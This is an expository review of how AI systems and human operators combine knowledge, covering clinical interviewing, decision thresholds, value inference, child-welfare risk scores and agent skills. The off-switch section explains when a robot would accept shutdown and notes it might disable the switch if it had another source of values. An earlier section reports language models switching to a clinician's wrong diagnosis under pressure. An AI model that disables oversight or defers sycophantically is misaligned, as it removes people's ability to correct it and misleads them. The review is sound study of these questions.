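A good interviewer can recover much of it. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors took each patient's history and read the referral letter. The diagnosis the doctors reached at that point agreed with the one finally accepted for 66 of the patients.

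### Systems that ask questions

Hua and colleagues tested whether language models conduct this kind of interview. They wrote four cases, each beginning with a harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, then later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, a combination that can be life-threatening. They ran each case on three models, with and without an instruction to ask the questions most likely to change the assessment of urgency.

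| First reply | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The instruction made every model ask questions first, but only one of the three asked the question that would have revealed the diabetes. The test used only four invented cases, so it can't show how often this happens in practice. It suggests, though, that counting a system's questions is a poor way to judge how well it interviews.

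People also have to notice the AI's questions. In an early study by Sayres and colleagues at Google, almost nobody directly answered a chatbot's questions, which were scattered through long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then put the questions in a separate column from the chatbot's answers and trained the chatbot to ask them consistently.

They compared this version with an ordinary chatbot in a randomised study of 130 people who had health questions of their own. The new chatbot asked a specific question in about 88% of its first replies, against 8% for the ordinary one. People trying to find the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the new chatbot (5.0 turns against 3.3) and more often supplied details in response to questions. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference for which to use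 next time.

Asking questions therefore draws out more information. It is less certain whether this leads to better decisions, because this study measured satisfaction, not whether the answers were right. Sayres and colleagues also cite earlier research in which telling language models to ask clarifying questions worsened their performance.

A system that listens to the consultation spares the operator from retelling the case. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 family doctors in 260 simulated consultations, with another AI playing the patients. The system transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system,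 compared with 62.3% without it. Consultations with the system took about 11% longer.

Those figures somewhat overstate the tool's benefit, because doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool. The study also can't separate the benefit of the suggested questions from that of the suggested diagnoses. When the system's leading diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't, though this difference may be due to chance. A system that works from a transcript also doesn't receive anything a doctor notices but doesn't say aloud, such as how ill the patient looks.

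### Trials in which clinicians enter the whole case

Most trials with professionals give the clinician a written case, which avoids the problem of missing facts. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews two trials of GPT-4, an older language model. In the first, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, and GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

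Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, reused the first trial's cases with a version of GPT-4 designed for dialogue. The system made its own assessment, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and invited discussion. The researchers randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult the system before or after forming their own view.

| Who answered | Average score |
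|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI after forming a view | 82% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI first | 85% |

Neither group did better than the AI alone. This is unsurprising, because the doctors pasted the full text of each case into the system, so they had no extra facts about the patient and could contribute only their judgement. Studies that found larger gains probably have the same limitation. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, for example, 77.5% of students' leading diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4% without one. This is good evidence that the students learned from the model, but we can infer little from it about what the model could learn from them.

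Another problem in Everett and colleagues' trial was that the AI's second opinion partly reflected the doctor's own. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. But in the transcripts, when doctors entered their answers along with the case, the AI's list contained all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list contained all three diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case only 3% of the time.

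### How models respond to an operator's opinion

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in simulations with 61 difficult published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. When the models were given an expert's reasoning, the share of cases in which they listed the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain came from repeating the answer, which was in the expert's own list. When the models were given the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the worst-affected model.

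The researchers then had a simulated clinician argue against a model's diagnosis, sometimes correctly and sometimes for a plausible wrong answer. The last column below is the first figure divided by the second.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% | 1.9 |
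| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | About 4 |

By Bayes' rule, when the model changes its answer to agree with a clinician, she should multiply the odds that she, rather than the model, was right by this ratio. GPT-4o's agreement is almost no evidence that she was right, because the model would probably have agreed even if she were wrong. Agreement from GPT-5 with extended reasoning is much stronger evidence, but it also rejected most correct objections, so a clinician with useful private information would often fail to change its answer. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

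Operators can reduce the harm from sharing misleading reasoning with the AI by saying how sure they are. GPT-5 without extended reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of simulations on its own and in 65.1% after seeing a clinician's misleading reasoning. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident closed this gap without reducing the benefit of good reasoning. Lopez and colleagues also recommend getting the AI's opinion before entering one's own, at least with models that tend to agree. A doctor who does this can still protect her own judgement from the AI's influence by writing it down before seeing the AI's opinion and entering it afterwards.

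### Hunches without reasons

Better questions can recover a fact that an operator forgot to mention, but they may not help her explain a hunch. She can still tell the AI what she suspects, though Lopez and colleagues' results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model. When a clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis and gave reasons, GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 17% when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse, abandoning the right answer 43% of the time with reasons and 74% without.

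A bare hunch would therefore have influenced one model only a little and the other a great deal. The clinician was always wrong in this comparison, so the results can't show whether either model responds differently to good hunches. A system that met Collina and colleagues' condition would instead base its response on how often similar hunches had been right. It would need a record of past hunches and their outcomes, which an ordinary chat doesn't provide.

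### Shared awareness of the situation

Team researchers approach the same problem through situation awareness, a concept the engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995. Its three levels are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A nurse might see that a patient's blood pressure is falling, recognise internal bleeding and expect the patient to collapse within the hour. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extends this framework to teams that include AI.

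Team members have shared situation awareness if they have the same understanding of the parts of the situation that they all need to understand. This is made possible by a shared mental model, a common understanding that includes what the goals are and who does what. Neither requires everyone to have all the same information. For example, a nurse who suspects bleeding needs to tell the surgeon about it, but not about every reading that led her to suspect it. In decision theory terms, a fact is worth passing on if it could change what the recipient does.

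Lou and colleagues present a research agenda without new experiments. They point out that people often struggle to state their goals, which makes it hard to build a shared mental model with an AI that depends on what people tell it.

Simulations suggest that sharing more context does not always help. In the maze experiment, Shi and colleagues also passed on each model's full written response, including its reasoning where available. Success fell almost to zero, although one of the two models tested this way solved more than 85% of the mazes when it received the whole map. The information in the map was clearly useful, but another model's long commentary conveyed it poorly. Sharing opinions can also make them less independent. After Lopez and colleagues' models saw an expert's reasoning, the share of simulations in which they repeated at least three of the expert's recommended next steps rose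 from 20% to 54%. Neither experiment used human operators, so the results may not carry over to people, who can skim a long message or ask what it means.

Teammates share some things they never discuss, such as a sense of what counts as risky. Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TUX*, tried to measure this by asking 241 people and 200 AI agents to place ideas on a scale, such as placing bungee jumping between "stressful" and "thrilling". They gave each agent a written profile of its personality and decision-making style. People's answers were closer to those of the agent with the most similar traits than to those of a random agent, but the difference was small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). A personality description therefore seems to convey only a little of how someone sees a situation. The task had no right answers, so it measured whether people and agents think alike, not whether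 the people knew anything that would improve a decision.

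## How knowledge of what is at stake enters the decision

An operator who accepts every probability an AI system gives her may still not know what to do. Suppose tests confirm beyond doubt that a frail man has a slow-growing cancer. Surgery would probably lengthen his life but might leave him unable to live alone. Whether he should have the operation depends on how much each outcome matters to him, so a better diagnosis can't settle it. He may have told a nurse last year that he would hate to live in a care home, without anyone recording it. He may also have preferences he can't put into words until he has to choose.

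### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Treating a healthy person (a false positive) has a cost of C_FP, and leaving an ill one untreated (a false negative) has a cost of C_FN. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP from treating and p × C_FN from not treating, so treating is better when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a missed disease is five times as bad as a needless treatment, it is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. A patient with a 30% chance of disease should be treated only in the second case.

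The harm of each error is the loss from the wrong decision minus the loss from the right one for the same patient. Suppose treatment has a loss of 1 for every patient and untreated disease has a loss of 6. Failing to treat an ill patient then adds a loss of 5, and treating a healthy one adds a loss of 1, so the threshold is again 1/6. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that the losses from all four combinations of decision and disease reduce to a single number in this way. An operator therefore needs to judge only how bad one error is compared with the other.

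Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing, and another between testing and treating without a test. Suppose a test detects 90% of disease, wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and causes discomfort counted as a loss of 0.1. If a needless treatment counts as a loss of 1 and a missed disease as a loss of 5, the doctor should do nothing when the probability of disease is below about 4%, test when it is between 4% and 57%, and treat without a test when it is above 57%.

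If she knows that this patient would find the test an ordeal, and assigns that a loss of 0.5, testing is now worthwhile only if his chance of disease is between 13% and 29%. At 40%, she should treat him without testing first.

### Prediction and judgement

Textbook decision theory takes the payoffs as given. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat working out the payoffs as a separate task that takes time and effort, which they call judgement. Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. The decision is easy if the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent. Otherwise, it has to work out how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and by approving a fraud.

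In their model, a safe action has a known payoff. A risky action may be better or worse than the safe one in each possible state of the world, and the decision-maker can establish which only through judgement. For example, a patient might have disease A (60%) or disease B (40%). Medication, the safe action, has a payoff of 7 for either disease. An operation, the risky action, has a payoff of 10 if it suits this patient's life and wishes and 0 if it doesn't. Before thinking this through, the doctor gives the operation a 50% chance of suiting him if he has A and, separately, a 50% chance if he has B.

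| What the doctor knows | What she does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the disease nor the payoffs | Gives medication | 7 |
| The disease | Gives medication | 7 |
| The payoffs | Operates if that would suit him with either disease | 7.75 |
| Both | Operates if that would suit him with the disease he has | 8.5 |

A perfect diagnosis adds 0.75 with judgement but nothing without it, because an operation that might or might not suit him is worth only 5 on average.

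In the model, judgement also causes delay. Suppose thinking through one disease reduces the eventual result by a certain percentage.

| Cost of judgement per disease | Best result without a diagnosis | Best result with a diagnosis | Value of the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 6% | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 0% | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

As judgement becomes easier, a diagnosis at first becomes more valuable, because it lets the doctor think only about the disease the patient has. At this stage prediction and judgement are complements, so better prediction also makes an improvement in judgement more valuable. Once judgement is so easy that she would think through both diseases anyway, the diagnosis saves her less, and the two become substitutes. In their conclusion, Agrawal and colleagues say only that judgement must not be too difficult for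 the two to be complements, but their formal result, like the table, shows that the two become substitutes when judgement is easy enough.

Agrawal and colleagues also use the model to speculate about which decisions will stay with people. An organisation can work out the payoffs for common situations once and program the answer, and it can program a safe default for situations that the AI can't identify. They suggest that people are most useful in situations that the AI can recognise but for which nobody has yet worked out what to do. A better AI recognises more of these situations, so it may at first create more work for human judgement.

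They also assume that only people can work out the payoffs, because AI had no way to learn what people want outside simple closed environments. That assumption was too strong even in 2019. Computer scientists had been trying since 2000 to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

### Inferring values from choices

Inverse decision theory applies the threshold formula in reverse, inferring from someone's decisions how they weigh the two kinds of error. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose an analyst knows each patient's probability of a heart attack and sees that the doctor treats everyone above 1/6 and nobody below it. If she is minimising her expected loss, she must consider a missed heart attack five times as bad as a needless treatment.

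Clear cases reveal almost nothing about this ratio. Any doctor would treat a certain heart attack, however she weighed the two errors. The analyst needs cases near the threshold, and a sufficient number of decisions is

ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

ε is the margin of error, δ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds that margin, and d measures how common cases are near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738.

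An analyst could also use this method to look for discrimination. If a doctor treats insured patients at a lower probability of heart attack than uninsured ones, she apparently gives more weight to missing a heart attack in an insured patient.

The method's weakness is that a person acts on the probability she believes, which may be wrong. If a doctor treats whenever the true probability is above 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, at least three explanations fit her behavior.

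| Her estimate of the odds | How bad she considers a missed disease |
|---|---|
| Correct | Nine times as bad as a needless treatment |
| Three times too high | Three times as bad |
| Nine times too high | Equally bad |

All three doctors would make the same decisions. A doctor who exaggerates the odds of a disease would benefit from feedback on her estimates, but feedback would change nothing for one who estimates the odds correctly and dreads missing it.

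A decision based on private information can also look like one based on unusual values. In the X-ray example, the doctor considered a missed cancer three times as bad as a needless investigation. She investigated a patient to whom the AI had given a 20% chance of cancer, because she knew that the patient had no cough. An analyst who had only the AI's estimate would infer that her threshold for investigating was below 20%, and that she considered a missed cancer more than four times as bad as a needless investigation.

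Organisations can reduce this confusion by recording an operator's probability along with her decision, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their experiment with radiologists.

Laidlaw and Russell show that an analyst can still recover the values of a doctor who ignores part of the data, provided the doctor makes the best use of the rest. Under further conditions, this works even if the analyst doesn't know which data the doctor ignores, though it takes more decisions. But the proof requires the doctor to choose the best cut-off for the data she uses, and a doctor who exaggerates the odds doesn't do that.

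The problem is much worse if an observer assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour is then compatible with any set of goals. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything wrong. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these two are about equally simple, and an even simpler one is that the person's only goal is to do exactly what she does.

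An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Laidlaw and Russell, for example, assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption in the case of heart attacks, but it is harder to accept where people disagree about which decision is correct.

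### Stating the trade-offs in advance

An organisation can instead ask people to state their values openly. The standard method, multi-attribute utility, starts with a list of everything that matters to the decision. Someone scores each option from 0 to 1 on each item, gives each item a weight, and adds up the results:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Here u₁ is an option's score on the first item, w₁ is that item's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The scores for the frail man with cancer might be as follows.

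| Option | Length of life | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| No surgery | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Surgery has the higher total if length of life gets more than about 55% of the weight. The man and his doctor need to agree only on whether the weight is above or below that figure. They can also see what they disagree about, which is difficult when one of them has only a feeling that surgery would be wrong.

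The weights make sense only if we know what the scores represent. Nobody can sensibly say whether longer life matters more than independence without knowing whether surgery would add six months or six years. Adding up the scores also assumes that the value of extra years doesn't depend on how independent the patient would be. If he would want those years only in his own home, the formula must include an extra term for the combination of longer life and independence.

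The greater difficulty is that people often discover their values only when they face a real case. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may struggle to evaluate comparisons in the abstract and so give biased answers. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) found a similar difficulty in child welfare, where caseworkers must continually balance a family's needs against policymakers' demands.

 

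A caseworker may realise only during a visit how much a child depends on a grandmother, and a list of what is at stake may not include this. According to *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, one scoring algorithm kept workers from using their expertise to develop services for the whole family.

A person may also have no settled trade-off to report. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for someone who has several utility functions and so ranks neither of two options above the other. It therefore makes sense to treat stated weights as provisional and test them on past cases. If the formula's answer seems wrong to experienced operators, the cause may be a bad weight, a missing item or their own prejudice, and only discussing the case can show which.

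### Asking someone who knows the payoffs

People who can't write down their values may still recognise a bad proposal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let people switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The model applies equally to an AI system that can refer a decision to an operator.

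Suppose an action has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 20, and the person knows which will happen.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse than the alternatives if the person always chooses what is best for her, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. Her answer is a signal, so this is another case of the rule that information never has negative value to someone who uses it well. The answer can reflect what she knows as well as what she values. Even a robot with a perfect model of her preferences might need the off switch, because she might have information about the world that it lacked.

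Asking is worth less if she makes mistakes. In this example, it is worth 6 − 14e if she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The table compares this example with one in which the system is more confident, with a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 20.

| How often the person is wrong | Asking, at 60% confidence | Asking, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
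| Never | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.45 |
| 25% of the time | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 50% of the time | −1.0 | 4.25 |
| Best result without asking | 0 | 8.5 |

At 60% confidence, asking is worthwhile if she is wrong no more than 43% of the time. At 95%, an error rate of 10% is slightly too high for asking to be worthwhile. Even if she never errs, asking then gains only 1, so it isn't worthwhile if the time it takes her is worth more than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

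Their own model of error is kinder to people, because it assumes that they mostly err when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is how quickly the person's probability of allowing an action rises with its value to her, and a correction is any answer that goes against the robot's best guess. Asking is therefore most useful when the robot is very uncertain and the person's answers depend strongly on what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

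The kind of error matters too, because an operator who approves everything brings the 6 back down to −2, the result of acting without asking. This is a real risk, since Allegheny County's call workers investigated most of the families that a faulty score had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation.

Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excessive uncertainty made it more willing to accept correction but worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had more actions to choose from. In the game, the robot also can learn about the person's values only from her answer. If it had another source, it might have a reason to disable the off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

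### Whose values count

The off-switch game includes only one person, and only her interests matter. But in most organisations, the operator who answers is not the person the result will affect. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied this problem among users of Allegheny County's risk score. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for about 37.5 hours.

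The score estimates the probability of problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The workers mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Some rejected the idea of basing decisions on long-term risk, which they considered outside their role. Others thought considering long-term risk might usefully complement their focus on immediate danger, but didn't know how to combine the two.

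One screener also objected that the risk of removal was "inherently going to be increased by our involvement", because only the agency can remove a child. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm and removal are different outcomes, since a child may suffer harm that no court hears about.

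Neither outcome measures whether an investigation would help, and the decision to investigate should depend on that. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports that research has consistently found that child-welfare algorithms focus narrowly on the risk of maltreatment and overlook families' strengths. It cites work showing that the tools used a family's cooperation with caseworkers to predict risk instead of assessing whether the agency's services worked.

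The workers' objections don't prove that their own aim was better, because a child who is safe tonight may be in serious danger next year, and a county can reasonably decide to count that. Kawakami and colleagues didn't measure what happened to the children, but their study supports Stapleton and colleagues' point that the workers and the tool were assessing different things, which makes it unfair to compare their accuracy directly.

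Operators also have their own interests. Some workers accepted high scores against their judgement because managers reviewed how often they overrode the tool, or because they found it tedious to write the explanation required for an override. One screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but the researchers then watched her change a recommendation after seeing a high score that was still below the threshold for mandatory investigation.

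An organisation that looks only at the final decisions can't tell these motives apart. In one case, workers corrected the estimated probability by rejecting a score that was high because of the father, who they knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, a supervisor decided against investigating a family with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening the caseworkers, which the county might or might not want its staff to consider. A screener who discounts a score because she cares about immediate safety is judging a different outcome from the one the score predicts. The county could learn from the first kind of decision by updating its data, but the other two call for a decision about policy.

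Medicine divides the labour more clearly, at least in principle. The clinician knows more about the disease, while the patient has the better claim to say what the outcomes are worth to him. *two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* describes one earlier method that uses the clinician's estimate of the probability of disease and another that uses the patient's valuation of his current health.

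In child protection, the child and the parents may want different things, and the public has an interest in both preventing abuse and limiting intrusion into families. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports on design workshops with 35 people who worked in the system or had experienced its effects, where the questions included whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. A call screener can't settle that question by overriding a score, and the families she decides about can't override scores at all.

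## Capturing expertise before the decision

If an organisation relies on an operator to add her knowledge case by case, it doesn't have that knowledge when she is away or too busy. It can instead try to build the knowledge into the system beforehand. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) describes an early attempt. At the start of the twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks into American factories to record the workers' "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge". Workers had learned much of it by word of mouth, and some of it almost unconsciously, by watching.

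### Asking experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which applied if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. One of them, MYCIN, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those made by five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Experts can evidently put a good deal of what they know into words.

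MYCIN's rules covered what a fever implies, but a doctor still had to type in the facts of each case, including whether the patient had a fever.

Building such systems was slow. A programmer would interview an expert, write rules, find cases where the rules failed and return to the expert, and each new rule could interfere with the old ones. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Yuan notes that the bottleneck was worst where experts relied on things they could perceive but not describe.

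Psychologists responded with cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out the thinking behind skilled work. In Gary Klein's version, the interviewer asks about one difficult case rather than for general rules. She establishes what happened when, then asks what the expert noticed at each point and what a beginner would have missed. In 1993, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used this method with nurses who looked after premature babies. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before the tests showed it, but tended to attribute this to experience or intuition. Their accounts of particular babies yielded specific warning signs, including some that medical texts of the time did not list.

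So a person who can't explain a skill in general may still be able to explain it one case at a time. But a new nurse who reads that a change in a baby's colour is a warning sign still has to learn which changes matter, as Polanyi said of medical students and their textbooks. Experts can also be wrong about what they rely on, as Polanyi's cyclists were about how they kept their balance, so the warning signs they describe need checking against what happened to the babies.

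A newer method is to show experts an AI system's output and ask what is wrong with it. People often find it easier to object to a particular answer than to list in advance everything that would make an answer wrong. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit office that already had written assessment criteria. When its auditors worked with an AI model that applied these criteria, they found inconsistencies and refined the criteria.

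### Learning from recorded work

A model can also learn from records of people at work, without anyone having to explain anything. The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gave them an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Developers had trained it on past chats, labeled to show which ones top performers had handled.

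Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

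The researchers attribute the gain to the assistant passing on the habits of the best agents. As further evidence, weaker agents began to write more like strong ones, and agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was out of service. However, the assistant also suggested links to the company's technical documents, so some of the gain may have come from finding written information faster, which involves no tacit knowledge.

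The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom seen but which had enough examples in the training data. If a problem comes up once in 10,000 chats, a record of 50,000 chats contains about five examples, which may be too few to learn from. An experienced agent who remembers one of those five can still contribute useful knowledge.

Records of behaviour also contain mistakes. A model trained to imitate people learns what they usually do in a recorded situation and leaves out whatever made them act differently on a particular day. This was an advantage in the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues, where the "predicted judge" did better than the real judges. It would be a loss with the hypothetical buyer, because a model that imitated her orders without data on local events would learn her habit of ordering 6 units too many and fail to account for the festival.

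### What expert labels leave out

Developers of medical AI often have experts label thousands of examples, or take the labels from experts' past reports. Such labels can teach a model to recognise something the experts could not describe. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) give the example of a factory that checks car parts for paint flaws. From thousands of labelled images, a model acquires what they call "implicit procedural knowledge" of how to sort good parts from bad. The model may fail on a new kind of part, so they recommend that a person check its decisions on such parts.

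A label records the expert's conclusion, which is a problem if she used information that the model doesn't receive. In the X-ray example, 28% of the patients with a certain image have no cough. Suppose radiologists who know which patients have a cough label those without one "investigate" and the others "wait". A model that receives only the images will learn that 28% of patients with this image need investigating, but not which ones. If it has to give a single answer, it will output "wait" for all of them. More labels would make the 28% estimate more precise but wouldn't improve the answer for any particular patient.

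*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, describes a related problem at a large American hospital. Managers there evaluated five AI tools that had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. The managers then began to ask where the labels had come from.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing "know-what" from "know-how". A label contains know-what, such as the verdict that a scan shows cancer. That verdict may be quite uncertain, and experts use know-how to deal with the uncertainty, for example by consulting the patient's history or a colleague. The tools had learned the verdicts but not these ways of checking them. Testing a tool against more labels of the same kind would not have exposed this gap, because the test measures only how well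 the tool agrees with the people who labelled the data.

The field study covered a single hospital, so it can't show how often such tools disappoint. Models may still be able to learn know-how, because much of what Lebovitz and colleagues call know-how consists of steps that a radiologist could describe and a hospital could record, such as comparing a scan with an earlier one. Developers can also reduce the problem by recording how sure each expert was, or by replacing the expert's verdict with the result of a later test, such as a biopsy.

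### Skills and memory files for AI agents

Since language models began to work as agents, organisations have returned to writing expertise down. An agent skill is a package of instructions, examples and scripts that an AI agent uses for a recurring kind of task. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer tools for making skills. One recent system, COLLEAGUE.SKILL, drafts skills from a particular employee's workplace materials so an agent can follow that person's way of working.

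A skill has to be written in words, as MYCIN's rules were, but the words can be much looser. An expert system could not have used the instruction "Offer a discount only if the customer seems ready to leave" until a programmer defined "seems ready to leave". A language model can apply the sentence as it stands, using what it has learned from other people's writing. The employee needs to supply only what is specific to her firm or her own practice.

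An operator may still leave out the most useful part of what she knows. Marx and colleagues observe that an AI system often can't find the reason for a decision in a company's documents, and that written procedures can differ greatly from what people do. If a procedure says that all discounts need approval, but staff quietly make an exception for one long-standing customer, an agent that follows the document will wrongly require approval for that customer's discounts.

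Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, tested whether people would share this kind of knowledge. They recruited 61 professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing and gave each a simulated task from their field. The human resources staff, for instance, had to respond to an employee who complained about a manager but asked them not to file or disclose the complaint. Participants wrote what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model then turned their answers into a draft skill, which the participants could correct.

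Finally, the participants decided whether their organisation could add the material to a shared repository. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that AI systems would use it and the other half that human professionals would use it.

| | For use by AI | For use by people |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed any reuse | 77% | 97% |
| Expected to lose influence as an expert (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Expected to lose control over how others interpret the material (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 3.9 |
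| Would share more if able to correct or withdraw it (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Would share more if credited (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.0 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the first is based on seven refusals in one group and one in the other. Both groups worried most about others using their advice out of context. People in the AI group were more likely to mention losing their jobs (five people against one) and less likely to mention helping others (eight against 16). Those who agreed to share with AI released conversations less often than written reasoning, though that difference could be due to chance.

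Workers might refuse more often than participants in a paid study, or less often if their employers give them no choice. Song and colleagues also asked people to share only what they had managed to write down. Participants made few corrections to the draft skills, which suggests that the model summarised them fairly. But the drafts may still have been incomplete, because people can't easily notice when something they do without thinking is missing.

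Memory files capture expertise without a separate writing task. An AI assistant keeps notes on the decisions and reasons that come up while someone works with it, and consults them later. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a way for assistants to consult one another's notes. In the paper's example, Alice is stuck on a login problem that her colleague Bob solved three months ago. Her assistant queries Bob's, which returns Bob's reasoning with his name attached, and Bob doesn't have to stop work.

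Each person's notes stay on their own system, and a central server stores only the information needed to route questions. Sundaresan suspects that people would contribute less to a central store in which every note is visible, but treats this as a hypothesis, since studies of workplace monitoring have had mixed results. Notes are unavailable when their owner's device is offline, and the network is of little use until enough people have joined. A prototype has been built, but nobody has yet measured whether the design helps a company.

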